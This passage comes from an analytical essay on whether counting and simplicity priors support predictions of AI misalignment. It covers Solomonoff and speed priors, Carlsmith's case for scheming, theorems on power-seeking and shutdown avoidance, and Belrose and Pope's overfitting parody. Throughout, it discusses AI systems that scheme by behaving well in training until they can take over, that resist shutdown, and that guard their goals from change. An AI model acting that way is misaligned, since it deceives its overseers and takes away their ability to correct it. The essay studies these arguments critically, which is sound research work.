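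This prior doesn't treat all narrow ranges as improbable. Pruss considers a distribution that puts all its probability on the single number 10^1000. Writing this distribution takes 23 characters, plus the end symbol. With 96 symbols to choose from, the number gets a probability of at least 96^−24, or about 10^−48, even though a range containing only one number has zero width. He thinks this is the right result, because physicists should have given some probability to the exponent in Newton's law of gravity being exactly 2.

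A fixed language contains only countably many descriptions, meaning that we could put them all in one endless list. Pruss (2019) argued in *Regularity* that a single probability measure can therefore give every describable possibility some positive probability. In a comment on the post, he acknowledged that the random-symbol method may not fully achieve this, since a set might be describable in a language even if none of its members are. He developed the approach further in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* (2021).

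The recipe answers the objection that no prior over an infinite range can add up to 1. It also means we no longer have to choose between a constant K and its rewritten form C = e^(−K). An even spread over C is the same as a density of e^(−K) over K, and the language can describe this distribution along with many others. But the weight each distribution gets depends on the language. Pruss concedes that the probabilities are very hard to calculate, and that he doesn't know whether the fine-tuning argument would succeed with them.

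### When counting and simplicity agree

Simplicity weights can come from counting bit strings. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. If a machine reads a program from the start of each string and ignores the remaining bits, a 5-bit program leaves 15 bits free, so 32,768 of the strings run it, or 1 in 32. A 15-bit program leaves 5 bits free, so 32 strings run it, or 1 in 32,768. These shares, 2^−5 and 2^−15, are the weights that a simplicity prior would give, and they would be the same for strings of 40 bits.

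A commenter used this connection to defend the counting argument against Belrose and Pope. When counted, instructions such as "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus" far outnumber "the goal is helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "the goal is" is a shorter instruction than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random bits come next in memory can fill in the goal. If "the goal is" takes 10 bits and the name of the goal takes 20, a program that pursues some goal or other has a weight of 2^−10, while one that pursues helpfulness has a weight of 2^−30, about a million times less.

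But this assumes that every goal has a name of the same length. If "helpfulness" had a one-bit name, half of the programs that start with "the goal is" would pursue it. The example shows that counting programs agrees with a simplicity prior, but it doesn't show that counting goals does.

The agreement also has exceptions. Lang points out in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* that a hypothesis with no short program can still get a lot of weight from many long ones. For example, 32,768 programs of 30 bits each have a combined weight of 2^−15, the same as a single 15-bit program. A prior based only on the shortest program would count only one of them.

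Counting goals is arguably redundant if it agrees with weighting them by simplicity, and we can't tell from the count alone which kind of goal is more probable. We also need to know how long the goals' descriptions are. Suppose there are 2^100 goals that would lead an AI to scheme for every goal that wouldn't, a ratio that Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses as a toy example. If each scheming goal takes 100 bits more to specify, the two groups have equal total weight. If it takes 110 bits more, the non-scheming goals are, as a group, about a thousand times more probable.

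Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, raises a deeper version of this objection. Solomonoff's prior starts with fair coin flips, which makes it look like an application of the principle of indifference, but one can construct exactly the same class of priors from biased coins by changing the machine to compensate. These priors predict well in the long run because they give some weight to every computable hypothesis. Sterkenburg doubts that either indifference or a preference for simplicity adds anything to this explanation.

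Weighting by simplicity can also count one consideration twice. Someone might argue that scheming goals are both more common and simpler than others. Carlsmith notes that the second point adds something only if "simple" means more than "common in the space of goals". Otherwise, if the odds of scheming are already 1,000 to 1 because scheming goals are so common, multiplying by another 1,000 for simplicity would wrongly produce odds of a million to one.

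### Changing the language

Description length depends on the language. According to the invariance theorem, though, it can't depend on it too much. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x,

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A. The reason is that a program in A will run in B if we put an interpreter for A in front of it. The interpreter has a fixed length, however long the program is.

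The constant c hardly matters for long sequences of data. If c is 1,000 bits, the shortest descriptions of a million-bit sequence in two languages can differ by at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol. But a difference of c bits changes a design's weight by a factor of 2^c, or about 10^301 when c is 1,000. Sterkenburg adds that if we fix the sequence first and then choose the languages, the difference in description length can be "literally anything".

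Suppose that an AI will have one of two goals, and that two languages describe them as follows.

| Language | Aligned goal | Misaligned goal | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 30 bits | 1,048,576 to 1 for alignment |
| B | 30 bits | 10 bits | 1,048,576 to 1 against alignment |

These figures are consistent with the invariance theorem as long as c is at least 20. The same AI has a probability of being misaligned of about one in a million under language A and almost 1 under the other language. Someone who can't decide between the languages might give each a weight of 1/2, which makes the probability about 1/2. With a weight of 90 per cent on A, it is about 10 per cent. In both cases, the answer depends almost entirely on how much the person trusts each language.

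It may be hard to rule out language B as unnatural, because which description is shorter depends on the language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives the example of a string that starts with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. But in a language with a built-in command for "ten zeros, then ones", the second program could be shorter. The same problem arises with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler to us, but someone whose language had a basic word for grue instead of green would need a longer phrase to describe green.

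A scheming AI is a bit like a grue emerald, because it does what its designers want until it has a chance to take over. Describing that behavior in English takes more words than "it does what its designers want". But a description that is short in English may not be short in an AI's internal workings, and a network trained on human writing may already have a short way to point to human values, or to some other goal.

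We could choose the language used to measure simplicity by studying what trained networks represent, but the prior would then depend on evidence about training as well as on simplicity. Saying that neural networks approximate Solomonoff's method isn't enough either, because Sterkenburg shows that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of language and time limit.

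### Evidence that fits both hypotheses

Defenders of simplicity priors reply that the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose users of languages A and B both see evidence that is 2^30 times more likely if the AI is misaligned. The user of A started with odds of 2^20 to 1 for alignment and now has odds of 2^10 to 1 against it. The user of B started with odds of 2^20 to 1 against alignment and now has odds of 2^50 to 1 against it. Both now give misalignment a probability above 99.9 per cent. Their odds still differ by the same factor, but this no longer makes much practical difference.

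Neth explains that a similar result holds for all of Solomonoff's priors. Each gives positive probability to whatever the others do, so with more and more data their predictions almost certainly converge. But the result doesn't establish how soon they converge, and it doesn't help when two hypotheses predict the same data. For example, an aligned AI and a careful schemer might behave the same way in every test.

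Sterkenburg presents another guarantee, based on surprise. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and it happens, the forecaster's surprise is −log₂ p bits. A forecaster who averages over hypotheses with prior weights will never accumulate more than n bits of surprise above the total for a hypothesis with prior weight 2^−n. This is reassuring for someone predicting the weather, who can make a few bad forecasts and then improve. But if language A's user gives a takeover a probability of one in a million and it happens, the user's surprise is only about 20 bits, well within the guarantee, and there may be nobody left who can learn from the mistake.

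Computers also can't calculate Solomonoff's priors exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every sequence. Defenders recommend using approximations that computers can calculate. Neth argues that two such approximations may never converge, so defenders can't rely on both convergence and approximation. He uses an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any prior that a computer can calculate, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the prior assigns a probability of at most one half. The prior's predictions of this sequence never become reliable, although a simple program can generate it.

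For example, someone who treats every bit as a fair coin flip will give the next bit a 1/2 chance of being zero even after a million zeros. Someone who starts with a small positive probability for "always zero" will by then be almost certain of it. Their predictions will never converge, even though both people can calculate them and have seen the same data.

### The argument that unprecedented catastrophes lack a stable probability

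The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* generalizes these difficulties to argue that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, meaning that it does not stay stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. By contrast, the probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because everyone accepts the same physics and new observations of the orbit bring their estimates together.

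The essay treats rival views of AI as two programming languages. One makes it easy to describe futures in which misaligned AI destroys humanity, as Yudkowsky expects. The other makes it easy to describe futures in which institutions cope. It is modelled on a paper by Bostrom that compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who would otherwise die. The author stresses that these languages are illustrations and that neither man is running such a program.

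Suppose that catastrophe has a probability of 0.9 under high-risk models of the future and 0.05 under low-risk models. If the high-risk models have total weight w, the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.9w + 0.05(1 − w). Now suppose that one language favors the high-risk models by some number of bits, and the other favors the low-risk models by the same number.

| Advantage | Language favouring high-risk models | Language favouring low-risk models |
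|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 bits | 73% | 22% |
| 5 bits | 87% | 8% |
| 20 bits | 90% | 5% |

A few bits are enough to produce most of the disagreement. The essay proves a general version of this result, assuming that the evidence barely favours either group of models, a condition it calls evidential screening. The invariance theorem limits the disagreement, because the advantage can't change by more than the total number of bits needed to translate between the languages in both directions. But this limit has little practical use if translation takes hundreds of bits.

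The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about evidence. The author claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. This is true of a model in which catastrophe can't happen until some later threshold, but not of one that gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance every year. The second model gives fifty safe years a probability of about 0.005, and a thousand safe years count against it by about 152 bits, far more than the 20 bits in our example. So whether the evidence is screened off depends on the particular models, and the fact that an event is unprecedented isn't enough to establish it.

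One commenter made a similar point using the example of a planet that no meteor has ever hit. If its inhabitants saw a moon-sized meteor heading for them, they could use physics to predict the result. The commenter thought that everyday evidence about algorithms, economics and politics could settle a great deal about AI in the same way. The author replied that astronomers agree about how meteors work, while the mechanism is in dispute for AI, and that even plenty of data won't help if both sides predict it equally well. The reply is fair for scheming AIs that behave perfectly in every test. But some models of scheming predict that researchers will catch weaker systems trying it, or find signs of it inside a network, and those predictions could turn out to be wrong.

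The essay also argues that the same evidence can push the two sides in opposite directions. If an AI finds many unknown security flaws, one side may conclude that capabilities are advancing faster than control, while the other expects the warning to lead to regulation. This is plausible, but a difference in language isn't enough to cause it. Two people who agree on what each precise hypothesis predicts must shift their odds between those hypotheses by the same factor. They can move apart only if they disagree about those predictions, or if their priors group different hypotheses together under headings such as "high risk". Evidence that pushes people apart also isn't screened off in the essay's sense, so divergence and screening off are separate explanations for persistent disagreement.

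The essay also considers the definition of existential catastrophe, which is often the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can prove that a loss is permanent, since people might recover later. Any program that sorts simulated futures into catastrophes and non-catastrophes has to stop at some point, so it will get some of them wrong. We can avoid this by asking a question with a deadline, such as whether an AI will have taken control from humans by 2050. This question is narrower, and its terms still need definitions, but no one has to look infinitely far ahead to answer it.

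One proposed remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on an observable event that would have to precede catastrophe, such as an AI acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources by itself, and on which way it should move their estimates. Suppose both sides agree that this has a 50 per cent chance of happening within five years under the high-risk models and a 5 per cent chance under the low-risk models. If it happens, the odds shift towards high risk by a factor of ten, or about 3.3 bits. If it doesn't, they shift towards low risk by a factor of 1.9, or about 0.9 bits. Such tests would help people whose priors differ by a few bits, but it would take many of them to overcome a difference of 20 bits.

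### Simple goals and the cost of scheming

Some writers argue more directly that simplicity favours misalignment, because human values are complicated while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways this might matter in training. A simpler goal might take fewer of the network's weights to store, which would leave more of them for getting a higher reward. Alternatively, training might favour simpler networks even when they earn the same reward as more complex ones.

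Both versions apply to the simplicity of the whole network, and a simple goal doesn't guarantee a simple network. Suppose a schemer's goal is 15 bits shorter than an aligned system's, but the schemer needs 20 extra bits of machinery to work out when to behave well and when to stop. The schemer is then 5 bits longer overall, so it is 32 times less likely under a simplicity prior. If both systems already have that machinery because their work requires strategic planning, the schemer's simpler goal makes it about 33,000 times more likely.

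Scheming also takes time. A schemer has to think about what its trainers want as well as what it wants itself. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, but a speed prior penalises slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study one that gives a program of n bits a weight of

2^−n / t,

where t is the time it takes to produce its output. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. If a schemer's program is 20 bits shorter than an aligned one but takes twice as long, the odds still favour the schemer by 524,288 to 1. It would have to take about a million times as long to cancel its advantage.

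Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior does even less to make scheming unlikely. Filan and colleagues show that it is roughly equivalent to a weight of 2^−2n / t, so shorter programs get twice the advantage in bits. The odds in favour of the same schemer would be about 550 billion to 1. Whether a speed prior makes scheming unlikely therefore depends on how it trades running time against program length.

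Carlsmith thinks scheming's disadvantage in speed probably outweighs its advantage in simplicity, though he isn't sure that either matters much. This is compatible with the calculations above, because real training may weight time and length quite differently from these formulas. He adds that both might matter more early in training, when a network has less capacity to spare.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay accepted that deception takes extra computation, but thought this might be very weak evidence against scheming by a powerful AI. When we ask what such an AI will do, we have already assumed that it has enough computation to make long-term plans, so scheming would require only the extra thought needed to apply that ability to its own training.

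## Checking whether the conclusion holds under every reasonable measure

Equal weights, simplicity weights and speed priors can give very different probabilities of misalignment, and nobody has shown which of them is correct. Defenders of the narrow-target argument can reasonably reply that we may not have to choose. If acceptable goals are rare under every reasonable measure, misalignment is likely whichever measure is right. A participant in one LessWrong discussion made this defense, claiming that AIs seem to care about something other than human values on every measure that looks reasonable or can be defined well.

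This kind of reasoning is often sound. A driver who can't remember whether a bridge's weight limit is in US tons or metric tonnes can still safely take a small car across.

### A bound over a set of measures

Let M be the region of misaligned designs and S the set of reasonable measures. The reply claims that, for some small number ε,

μ(M) ≥ 1 − ε for every measure μ in S.

Suppose S contains three measures, which give acceptable designs a share of one in a thousand, one in a million and one in 10^20. All three make misalignment at least 99.9 per cent likely, and so does any weighted average of them, so we can reach that conclusion without choosing between them. The toy network with eight settings supports a weaker conclusion. Its probability of misalignment was 3/8 with indifference over weights, 1/2 over goals and 3/4 over behaviours, so the highest lower bound that holds under all three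 is 3/8.

The bound depends on which measures belong to S. If S contains every probability measure, the bound is worthless, because one of those measures gives probability 1 to a single aligned design. But excluding a measure because it makes alignment likely would assume the conclusion, so we need a test of reasonableness that doesn't depend on alignment.

The LessWrong commenter who imagined an enormous transformer suggested a test, arguing that almost any way of setting up the space makes friendly goals rare unless somebody puts in a lot of very specific information. But developers do put in specific information, in the form of human writing and human feedback. A measure that described the results of training would contain a great deal of it, so this test leaves only measures that ignore how people build AI. As with wings, something that is rare in the space can still be common in practice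 if a process selects for it.

We could accept the test for a prior that deliberately ignores training, but the bound would then hold only for that prior. Suppose every measure in S makes misalignment at least 99.9 per cent likely, and we then learn something about training that is 10,000 times more likely if the AI is aligned. Under a measure that made misalignment exactly 99.9 per cent likely, the probability falls to about 9 per cent.

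*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more careful test. Tarsney considers an agent that assigns each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and sets three conditions that a probability distribution over those utilities should meet if we know nothing about the agent's goals.

- **Symmetry.** Swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
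- **Regularity.** The distribution rules nothing out, so every region of possible utilities with some volume has some probability.
- **Non-uniformity.** The agent has probability zero of valuing all outcomes equally, since it would then have no goals.

Infinitely many distributions meet these conditions, and none of them refers to power or human values. Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are evenly spread or independent of one another.

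### Goals that favour keeping options open

The best mathematical results of this kind concern instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for a wide range of goals. For example, suppose an AI can stop, which leads to outcome A, or continue, which lets it choose between B and C. Its utilities for the three outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

| Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Better choice |
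|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Stop |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Stop |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Continue |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Continue |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Continue |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Continue |

Continuing is better in four of the six cases, because stopping is better only when A has the highest utility. This holds for any three distinct utilities. If the AI settles ties by coin flip, it continues with probability 2/3 under every distribution that meets Tarsney's conditions, so the conclusion doesn't depend on choosing one measure. With 999 outcomes to choose from instead of two, the probability would be at least 99.9 per cent for distinct utilities.

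*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves more general results for an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. In the paper's main example, the agent can enter the left room, enter the right room, or shut down permanently. The right room has two states where the agent can stay indefinitely, while the left room has only one, plus another that the agent can visit every other step.

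Going right is provably better than going left for most reward functions. The proof pairs each function that favours left with one that favours right by swapping the rewards of matching states in the two rooms. Different functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

Turner and colleagues also showed that, for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is best under at least half of the ways of assigning any given set of rewards to states. Turner and Tadepalli raised this bound to three-quarters for the same example in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The agent could stay in any of three other states instead of shutting down, so shutdown can be the only best choice in at most a quarter of cases.

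Turner and colleagues define power in a state as, roughly, the best reward the agent could get from then on, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 once it has shut down, which is the average of one random draw, and 2/3 in the right-hand room, which is the average of the better of two draws.

Even so, the agent doesn't always prefer the more powerful position. In another of their examples, one route leads to three possible destinations, while a second leads more directly to two of the three. The longer route gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it has only a 1/3 probability of being the better route, because it is a detour unless the agent most wants the destination that the shorter route doesn't reach.

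### Why a real AI may be an exception

Designers know something about the goals they are trying to produce, so a realistic distribution over an AI's goals won't be symmetric. Turner and colleagues' theorems also cover asymmetric distributions, but the result for these is weaker. If you take any distribution and shuffle which outcomes get which utilities in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting distributions favour keeping options open as favour the alternative.

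Suppose designers want the AI to stop, and training gives it a 90 per cent chance of caring only about A, a 5 per cent chance of caring only about B, and a 5 per cent chance of caring only about C. Continuing is then best with probability 0.1. Shuffling the outcomes produces two more distributions, in which the 90 per cent goes to B or to C, and continuing is best with probability 0.95 in both. Two of the three distributions favour continuing, as the theorem requires, but the distribution that describes this AI favours stopping.

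Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their use of "most" counts every shuffled version of a reward function equally, although some may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That claim is about how well designers can specify what they intend, and counting the shuffled versions isn't enough to establish or refute it.

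Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that we can learn little about any particular agent from facts about shuffled goals. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would have made it do something else. The rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with any of them, but mistakes in training needn't look like random swaps. A coffee-making robot might come to value weak coffee too highly, but it is much less likely to value spilled coffee exactly as much as its designers valued a full cup.

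Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there over entering either room. We can likewise divide A in our small case into three outcomes, in which the AI counts white, black or grey sheep. Stopping then leads to three of the five outcomes, so it is better for three-fifths of the ways of assigning distinct utilities, up from one-third.

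Accepting this result would mean that designers could keep an AI from resisting shutdown by offering it a Dreamland. One could instead reply that any sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but accepting it means giving up the way of counting outcomes that made shutdown look unattractive. The probability is 2/3 under every symmetric distribution over A, B and C, but 2/5 under every symmetric distribution over the five outcomes. The theorems therefore remove the need to choose a measure only once someone has chosen the list of outcomes.

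The event also differs from misalignment. As Thorstad notes, even an agent that wants to help humanity or save the whales would like to be in a good position to achieve its goals. To conclude that power in this sense leads to catastrophe, we also need the premise that Svarc asked for, that seizing power would be the agent's best option all things considered.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner concluded from the theorems that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with ours. He later changed his mind, and now describes both of his papers on the subject as irrelevant counting arguments. The theorems are about behaviour that is optimal for a reward function. He argues that in modern training, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and a network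 that has learned from rewards needn't be trying to maximise them. He still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to agents that plan using their own utility function.

One response to Turner is that we should understand optimal behaviour even if real systems never reach it, because developers often use training algorithms that provably approach it in the long run. This is a good reason to study optimal agents, but it doesn't tell us which reward function to study, and the developers choose the reward function.

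### How much survives if goals are random

Gallow asks in *Instrumental Divergence* what would follow if an AI's desires were random. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and represents its desires by giving each possible world a number, which is higher the more Sia wants that world. He assumes that the numbers are independent, that they all have the same expected value, and that each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it. Each world includes what Sia does as well as what happens afterwards, so an AI that loves calculating digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to conquer the Earth.

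In a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts with different expected consequences. So if its only options are to seize some resources or leave them alone, the probability that it seizes them is 1/2, however useful they would be. With more than two acts, some may be more likely than others, but Gallow proves that each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25 per cent for three acts.

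He does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. If Sia's desires for the different worlds follow the same bell curve, the spread of its possible expected utilities for an act is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds the act might lead to. This is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for an even chance of two results and 0.5 for an even chance of four. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best one available, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, their probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

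Sia also tends to favour acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it can take one of five prizes, offered on successive days. If the strength of its desire for each prize is drawn from the same bell curve, each is equally likely to be the one it wants most, so it turns down the first with probability 4/5. But this bias can lead Sia to risk its survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it gets the same choice again if it is still alive. Other things being equal, the bias towards further choices makes it more likely to play.

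Finally, Sia tends to keep its present desires. Suppose that it could pick either a or b with its current desires, but would certainly pick a with new ones. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two worlds, while changing them leaves it only one. If the value of each world is drawn from the same bell curve, the probability that Sia keeps its desires is 2/3. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the general idea behind this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

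Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. An act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

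The biases can also work against each other. Seizing power may allow more plans later, which counts in its favour, but its results are harder to predict, which counts against it. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow wrote, "I've no idea which of these biases will win out".

Some philosophers object to an earlier step in the argument. Arguments for instrumental convergence assume that acquiring vast resources would promote almost any goal. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers two leading kinds of account of what it means to promote a goal, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither supports the alarming conclusion.

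### When more power settles the choice

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power by default. He describes a position by its lotteries, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it, because the agent can never do worse there and will do better for some goals.

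The result is stronger if the larger position expands the options in every direction. Suppose one position gives the agent an equal chance of A, B and C, while another lets it choose any probabilities for the three. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes can do better in the second position, so under all of Tarsney's distributions it chooses that position with probability 1.

Real choices are rarely like this, because gaining some options usually means giving up others. We might then compare only the sizes of two sets of lotteries, without asking whether they contain the same outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do when they relabel states. But Tarsney proves only that an agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more options. In his example, going up gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6,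 2/3, 1/6). Both move probability from A to B and leave C alone, so going down is better exactly when the agent prefers B to A, which has a probability of 1/2 whether going down offers one of these lotteries or both.

If continuing has drawbacks or risks, the conclusion again depends on the measure. Suppose the AI that can stop or continue now has a 10 per cent chance of failing if it continues, which would leave it with a utility of 0. If its utilities for A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and 1 in some order, continuing is still better in four of the six possible orders. If they are 0, 0.95 and 1, continuing is better in only two, because a certain 0.95 is better than a 90 per cent chance of 1. Both sets of utilities are compatible with a symmetric distribution, and the probability of continuing depends on how much weight the distribution gives each set.

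Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face. He thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about whatever it liked would have to give up very few options to gain that power. So the strength of the prediction depends on what the AI could achieve as well as on how we measure its possible goals.

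### Counting the measures themselves

Defenders of the narrow-target argument might claim only that almost all measures make friendly goals rare, even if a few don't. The commenter with the enormous transformer argued this in May 2026, in the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*. The commenter said that we could spread our uncertainty over many spaces, and that minds that value human happiness take up a large share of almost none of them. The post's author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, and open to the same objections. To say that almost all measures have some property, we need a measure over measures.

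Suppose there are eleven designs, of which one is aligned. A measure assigns each design a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. If we spread our confidence evenly over all such sets of probabilities, only one measure in 1,024 makes alignment more likely than not, and the average probability of alignment is 1/11. If we instead treat the ten misaligned designs as a single possibility and spread our confidence evenly over the probability of alignment, from 0 to 1, half of the measures make alignment more likely than not, and the average is 1/2.

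These averages are the same as the probabilities we would get by being indifferent over the eleven designs, or over "aligned" and "misaligned", in the first place. In general, if Π is a probability measure over measures, then the overall probability of misalignment is

P(M) = ∫ μ(M) dΠ(μ).

This is a single prior like any other, and a different Π would give a different prior. Adding a third level to choose between versions of Π would only repeat the problem.

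A claim about all the measures in a set avoids this regress because it has no exceptions to count, so the 2/3 result for stopping and continuing needs no measure over measures. But someone then has to justify which measures the set includes, and Tarsney's symmetry condition excludes any distribution in which the designers' efforts make the AI more likely to want some outcomes than others.

The commenter also asked whether the author would give even odds to a superintelligence spending its time building anime cat-girls. The author wouldn't, but didn't think deep ignorance justified any other precise figure either. Nearly all very specific goals are improbable under any measure, just as nearly all designs in an endless list are. Which goals are the exceptions depends on the measure, and the goal that designers are training for is an obvious candidate.

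The two disagreed less than their argument suggests. The commenter gave some figures, admittedly off the top of their head, to illustrate how much the count contributes. A superintelligent network picked at random might have odds of 1 to 10^9999 of being friendly. If developers started from a network trained on human data, the probability of it being friendly might average around 20 per cent, and further training might raise that to about 50 per cent. Even for this defender of counting arguments, most of the work is finding out how the details of training change the starting figure.

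## Testing the counting method on a case with a known answer

We can test how well counting works on networks that people have already trained, even though we can't check a prior over superintelligent systems against the systems themselves. Belrose and Pope tried this in 2024 with Carlsmith's 2023 counting argument for scheming. They argued that the same reasoning leads to a confident prediction about ordinary neural networks, and that the prediction is badly wrong.

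### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

The narrow-target argument compares acceptable goals with all possible goals, while the argument in *Scheming AIs* compares only the goals that would lead an AI to perform well in training. If developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during a training episode (roughly the period over which they reward results), four kinds of AI could score well.

- One wants gold coins, as its developers intended.
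- One wants something that goes along with gold coins in training, such as round gold objects.
- One wants the reward itself.
- One is a schemer, which wants something else in the long run, such as as many paperclips as possible.

An AI of any of the first three kinds needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer could want paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else over the long term, provided that scheming is a good way to get it. So more of the high-scoring goals belong to schemers. According to the strict counting argument, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal. Even if training produces another kind of AI, it may still be misaligned, since an AI that wants only reward isn't what the developers intended.

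Carlsmith explains the strict counting argument but doesn't rely on it. It would work if training were equally likely to produce each high-scoring system, but he doubts this is a good approximation. Training might favour or disfavour schemers as a group, however many of them there are. He compares this to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio may not matter much.

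The hazy counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, does influence him. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong account of why training would avoid this, the possibility deserves "substantive weight". The number of goals still matters, because Carlsmith wouldn't give much weight to a possibility that depends on one peculiar goal, such as an AI behaving well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises. He admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled, and would like somebody to break it into parts that people could examine separately.

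Some argument of this kind accounts for a decent portion of Carlsmith's overall estimate of about 25 per cent, which he says is a gut estimate. It applies to a model that is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation, after developers have trained it by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks.

Carlsmith also shows why even his toy ratio of 2^100 scheming goals to every non-scheming one might not matter. He supposes that each step of gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve its score, can cut the space of goals by at least half. A preference for non-schemers equivalent to 100 of these steps would offset that ratio and make the odds even, and one equivalent to 120 steps would make them about a million to one against scheming. As he understands it, training a very large model might take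 more than a million steps.

This helps only if the steps select against scheming in particular. If schemers score the same as other models on every task, a million steps that reward high scores will leave the ratio at 2^100 to 1. The extra thinking that scheming requires may put schemers at a disadvantage, but we can't work out how large that disadvantage is by counting goals.

### A parody about overfitting

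A network overfits when it gets its training examples right without learning the pattern behind them, and so does badly on new examples. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope point out that a network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, while an overfitting network can do almost anything with them. There are therefore more ways to overfit, and by the strict argument's reasoning we should expect training to produce an overfitting network. Before deep learning took off, people commonly assumed that a model with more adjustable numbers than training examples would overfit.

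Belrose and Pope work through the example of adding two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible pairs, and 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one of these sums to each pair, correctly or not, so the number of functions is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828.

Training on 992 problems settles the answers for 992 pairs and leaves the others open. The number of functions that get every training problem right is therefore

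19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 10^430,096,561.

Only one of these functions is addition. For any pair outside the training set, one function in 19,999 gives the right answer, so on average these functions get about 5,000 of the remaining 99,999,008 pairs right, or 0.005 per cent. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share would get more than half of the new problems right, but their software rounded the answer to zero. We can still find an upper limit. If there are N new pairs, there are 2^N ways to choose which ones a function gets right, and at least N/2 of its answers must be correct, so the share is below

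2^N / 19,999^(N/2),

which is less than one in 10^184,000,000.

Real networks do much better than this. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues trained transformers on four-digit addition, with more than a thousand runs for each training set size. Performance began to improve more steeply with extra data at about 415 training problems. Belrose and Pope report that networks trained on 992 problems generalise to new ones.

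They also note that counting gives the wrong prediction about network size. A larger network can represent more functions, most of which are useless on new examples, so counting implies that it should generalise worse. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better.

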